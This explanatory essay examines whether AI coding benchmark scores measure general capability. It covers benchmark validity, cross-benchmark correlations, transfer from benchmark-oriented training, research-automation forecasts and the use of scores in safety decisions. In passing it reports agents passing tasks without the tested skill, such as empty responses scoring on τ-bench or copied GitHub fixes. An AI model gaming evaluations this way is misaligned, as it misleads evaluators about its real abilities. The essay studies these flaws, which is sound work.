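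Figures from inside AI companies suggest that progress on everyday work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon for 80% success on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts.

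Part of that gap may come from whose working times were used for comparison. If the companies based their task times on employees who knew the code, the 5-to-18-fold difference between maintainers and contractors could explain much of the gap. Naam's METR figures are also extrapolated from another index rather than measured directly, and four months is a short period for judging a trend.

Forecasts depend more on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. If agents' time horizon on internal work doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on METR's tasks, it would grow 33-fold and reach today's METR horizon in five doublings, or about 18 months. If the doubling time for internal work were twice as long, this would take three years, and METR's horizon would have grown another 1,000-fold by then.

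## What do coding scores say about general capability?

People who forecast AI progress often take rising coding scores as evidence that agents are probably also getting better at research, planning and other work that is harder to test. Whether that inference holds depends on what the scores measure.

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to test traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models. Benchmark builders start with an ability, choose tasks that should require it, decide how to score them, and then make a claim about the ability. An error at any of these steps can make the claim wrong.

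Bean and colleagues' main example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores. Citing it as a test of logical reasoning, as some people do, needs more support because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading academic conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16% used statistical tests or reported uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. SWE-bench's tasks are more realistic than most because they come from real GitHub issues.

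### What a general claim needs

A coding score is good evidence of general capability only if the grading is correct, the tasks are a fair sample of coding work, and coding ability correlates with other abilities.

An agent can pass a correctly graded task without having even the narrow ability the task is meant to test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates outcome validity from task validity. A benchmark has outcome validity if a passing grade means that the agent completed the task, and task validity if only an agent with the ability being tested can complete it.

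τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service, shows the difference. Some of its airline tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that does nothing leaves the ticket unchanged, so it passes. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks, while a real agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. Coding benchmarks have the same weakness when an agent copies the human fix from GitHub. The code works, so the grade is correct, but the agent didn't need to know how to fix the bug.

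Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and task validity in seven. Coding benchmarks are also unrepresentative of software work, because their filters remove most kinds of it. But even a perfectly graded and perfectly representative coding benchmark would be evidence of other abilities only if those abilities were linked to coding ability.

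### Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others

There is good evidence that coding scores are linked to general capability. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on a coding benchmark predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another mathematics benchmark would.

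The pattern is strong enough for Epoch AI to summarize each model with one number, its Capabilities Index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))**

On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from very low to very high over a small range of ability. Because the formula puts all benchmarks on one scale, Epoch AI can compare models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were run on.

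Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum captured about half of the variation. All the weights were positive and fairly similar, with 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific knowledge. The rest of the variation looked like noise, apart from one borderline pattern. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so the analysis filled the gaps with scores from similar models. This may have made the common pattern look stronger than it is.

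In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, across 53 models, benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, often agreed no better than benchmarks of two different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. This fits the idea of a common ability, but Desai and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks may fail to measure distinct abilities at all. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same ability. The study left out tasks with more than one step, so it doesn't cover coding agents. But most agent benchmarks also share a format, with a clear task and an automatic check, which may explain some of the agreement between them.

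### Why a correlation doesn't give a success rate

Even a perfect correlation would leave open how well a model does on work that nobody has measured. Suppose three models take a coding benchmark and then attempt some other kind of work, which could turn out to be easy or hard for them:

| Model | Coding score | Other work, if easy | Other work, if hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 45% | 2% |
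| Second | 70% | 65% | 5% |
| Third | 90% | 85% | 9% |

The rank correlation with coding is 1 in both cases. The coding scores correctly predict that the third model will do best, but they don't predict whether it will succeed 85% or 9% of the time.

Epoch AI's index has the same limit. Its formula uses a benchmark's difficulty to turn a model's ability into an expected score, and Epoch AI can estimate that difficulty only from the results of models that have taken the benchmark. Ge and colleagues partly got around this for coding by predicting difficulty from the tasks themselves. They also estimated a separate ability for each model and each scaffold, which let them use data from three coding benchmarks to predict results on a fourth better than a simple average did. But work with no tests or reference solution lacks much of the information their method needs.

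The ratio between two scores also doesn't measure how much more capable one model is than another. Epoch AI says that a value on its index has no meaning by itself. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150, and it could have picked any other two numbers. A model that scores 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than one that scores 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, makes a similar point about ordinary scores. Someone who answers six questions out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four.

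A high correlation may not even rank the models that a buyer is choosing between. Suppose there are three generations of two models each, and every generation beats the last on everything:

| Model | Rank in coding | Rank in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 6 | 5 |
| Old B | 5 | 6 |
| Middle A | 4 | 3 |
| Middle B | 3 | 4 |
| New A | 2 | 1 |
| New B | 1 | 2 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median even for benchmarks in the same category, but it comes from differences between generations. Within each generation, the better coder is worse at the other work. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models from many years tend to show higher correlations for this reason. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Such correlations are good evidence that a 2026 model is more capable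 than a 2023 model, but much weaker evidence about which of two models released in the same month is more capable.

### One ability or many trained skills?

Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations for the common pattern. The "deep" explanation is that models have a single underlying ability that governs how well they do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because their customers want models that can do many things.

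Benchmark scores would look about the same whether models have one underlying ability or developers train each skill separately. With one underlying ability, a model that gets better at coding should also get better at work nobody has tested. If developers train skills separately, the model improves only where somebody has made the effort, and work that is hard to measure would be the most likely to fall behind because it is also hard to train for. The correlations between scores can't show whether this is happening, because they cover only abilities that somebody has found a way to measure.

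The borderline pattern in Epoch AI's analysis is slight evidence for separate skills. Models that are good at computer use and office tasks have high values on it, while models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics have low values. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI calls the pattern "Claudiness" and suggests that it reflects Anthropic's priorities.

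Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same tendency in separate indices for the two subjects. Most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their overall index would predict. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their overall index. Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, or general ability may have caught up, but we can't tell which from the scores.

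A better test would use a new benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on it followed the common pattern, that would be evidence for a single ability. But as the essay notes, outsiders don't know what the models have trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

### Does training for one benchmark help elsewhere?

Researchers can test the link more directly by training a model for one benchmark and checking whether it improves on others. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, mostly from JetBrains, 2026) tests seven public models that other groups had trained to fix issues like those in SWE-bench.

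They wrote three new kinds of task from the code of Django, the project that supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified. A model had to write the body of a function from its description, complete a half-written function, or find and repair a function that the researchers had broken. They added LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. The table shows how many points four of the models gained or lost compared with the same model before the extra training:

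| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Across the seven models, scores on the other tasks fell in 18 of 28 comparisons, with a median change of −2.4 points. Six of the seven got better at writing functions, but six also got worse at repairing them. The decline in repair is surprising because repairing broken Django code is close to what the models had practiced.

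Many of these changes are small enough to be noise. Each Django test has 359 examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of around 2.6 points, and each model tried each example only once. Two models also lost points because they sometimes failed to follow the instructions. But if even a third of the 19 to 33 point gains on SWE-bench Verified had carried over to these tests, the improvement would be hard to miss.

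A more serious limit is that Shibaev and colleagues tested the models without a scaffold, on tasks that take a single answer, whereas the models had been trained as agents, reading files and running commands over many steps. If the training mainly taught them to search a project and use tools, these tests would not detect it, though those skills might help with much other agent work. The models are also small, with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Shibaev and colleagues accept that leading models have improved across a wide range of benchmarks, and they consider this stronger evidence of real progress. Shayanfar and colleagues, who cite the study, add that differences between the code changes in two benchmarks don't by themselves explain why an improvement fails to carry over from one to the other.

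Improvements to a scaffold carry over somewhat better, at least to other coding tasks. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) took eight scaffolds that had been automatically tuned on command-line tasks and tested them on DeepSWE v1.1. Agents could solve more of the tasks with seven of the eight than with the original scaffold, but on a benchmark of general tasks, seven of the eight did worse than the original. This is what one would expect if the tuning made changes that help with coding but do little for other work.

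The results for consistency were partly the opposite. Four of the scaffolds made agents less consistent on DeepSWE, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but more consistent on the general tasks. Whether an improvement carries over can therefore depend on whether researchers measure how many tasks an agent can ever solve or how consistently it solves them.

The tuning method also affects whether gains carry over to other benchmarks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compared scaffolds that two automatic methods had developed on the coding benchmark Polyglot. The scaffold from the paper's own method gained on both SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, while the other lost 3.4 points on the first and gained 1.6 on the second. So tuning on one benchmark can improve results on others, but a higher score on that benchmark doesn't guarantee it.

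### Training on tasks that a computer can check

Developers now train models on coding tasks in a way that closely resembles a benchmark. The model attempts a task, a computer runs the tests, and the model gets a reward if they pass. Training then makes the rewarded actions more likely. This form of reinforcement learning needs a very large number of tasks that a computer can grade without help.

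Training tasks, such as those in SWE-rebench V2, go through much the same filters as benchmark tasks. If reinforcement learning helps most with the kind of task it uses, scores on filtered benchmarks will rise faster than ability at the work the filters remove. The benchmarks would then become less representative each year, even if their tasks stayed the same.

Only part of this argument has direct evidence. Reward training does improve results on checkable coding tasks. DeepSWE-Preview, a model unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark scores, gained 19 points on SWE-bench Verified through this kind of training. But no available study shows that the training improves other work less. DeepSWE-Preview was the only one of the seven models that improved on more of the other tasks than it got worse on. One model's small gains are weak evidence that the benefits carry over, and the comparison included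 only tasks that a computer could check, so it didn't test other kinds of work.

The pace of progress also hasn't settled how well coding scores reflect general capability. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) revisited arguments that more reward training could bring very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. Those arguments suggested that METR's time horizon might reach eight hours by August. Progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the argument, but it concerns only checkable tasks, so it can't show whether progress on other tasks was slower.

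To measure the effect, a developer would have to test a model on two sets of tasks, one that a computer can grade and one that only experts can, both before and after reward training. Companies have both versions of their models but rarely publish such comparisons. Outsiders see only the finished model, which has also had many other kinds of training.

### Two views of where this leads

The disagreement matters most for forecasts about AI research. If agents can take over the work of AI researchers, AI could speed up its own development. Research includes plenty of checkable work, such as writing and speeding up code, but it also involves choices that can't be graded with a test, such as which question to pursue.

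In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of research seriously. But they think most tests of progress toward it use tasks with easily verified results, and so miss the part of research that is hardest for agents. Their main evidence is the experiment in which expert reviewers rejected both agent-written papers.

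Those two rejections show a gap, but they can't show that it is growing, because they come from a single point in time. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment regularly with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the papers while coding scores were still rising, that would be evidence against the group's view. METR found that the newest models it tested were somewhat better at designing evaluations than models from a year earlier, which suggests that models are already improving at open-ended work.

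The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to automate research much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of its forecasters say a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

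In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI would automate coding. The forecast depended on how long a horizon would be enough, and Kokotajlo cut that figure from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the method had "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon would correspond to full automation, so in effect a coding score was not a reliable guide to when AI would automate coding.

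They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up all the work of engineers at the leading companies, including work that tests can't check. But engineers can misjudge this speedup. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

The November forecast is based mainly on an estimate of this kind for research as a whole. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI speeds up progress about 1.7 times. With the same 80% share, METR's range would give about 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

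A speedup of 1.7 doesn't decide between the two views, because agents could produce it without doing any open-ended work. If AI makes a share *s* of research work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then:

**overall speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s / k)**

Suppose half of research work is checkable and AI makes that half six times faster. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.083), or about 1.7. Even if AI did the checkable half instantly, the overall speedup would be only 2. To make research five times faster, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work, probably including many decisions that no test can grade.

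How the speedup changes from here should therefore be more informative than today's estimate. If it levels off near its current value while coding scores keep rising, that would count against the AI Futures Project's view and fit the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe. A fivefold or tenfold speedup would be hard to explain if agents were still failing at the open-ended part of research.

### Coding scores in safety decisions

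AI companies also use coding scores to judge how dangerous a model might be. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it said that the ability to complete software tasks without help was part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It screened the tasks partly because impossible ones made models look less capable than they were. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch AI's index to look for signs that progress is accelerating. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

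A company would worry mainly about a score that is too low when the score is for a sales page, but errors in both directions do harm when it informs a safety decision. The company may release a model without the safeguards it needs if the score is too low, and may hold back a useful model or trust an agent to review code that the agent can't really judge if the score is too high.

Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of a set of tasks. One model really solves 55%, but the tests reject 20% of its correct solutions and accept 5% of its wrong ones. It scores 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 46%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. If the tests instead rejected 5% of correct solutions and accepted 20% of wrong ones, a model that really solves 45% would score 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 54%, and the company would add safeguards that the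 model doesn't need.

A score from single attempts can also understate what a persistent user could do. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This matters more for an attacker, who can see at once whether a break-in has worked, than for an ordinary developer, who has to work out which of the ten solutions is good.

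A model with a low overall score can still have a dangerous skill. Epoch AI points out that a highly specialized model can score low on its index and still be very capable in its field. A company that wants to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons therefore has to test those abilities directly.
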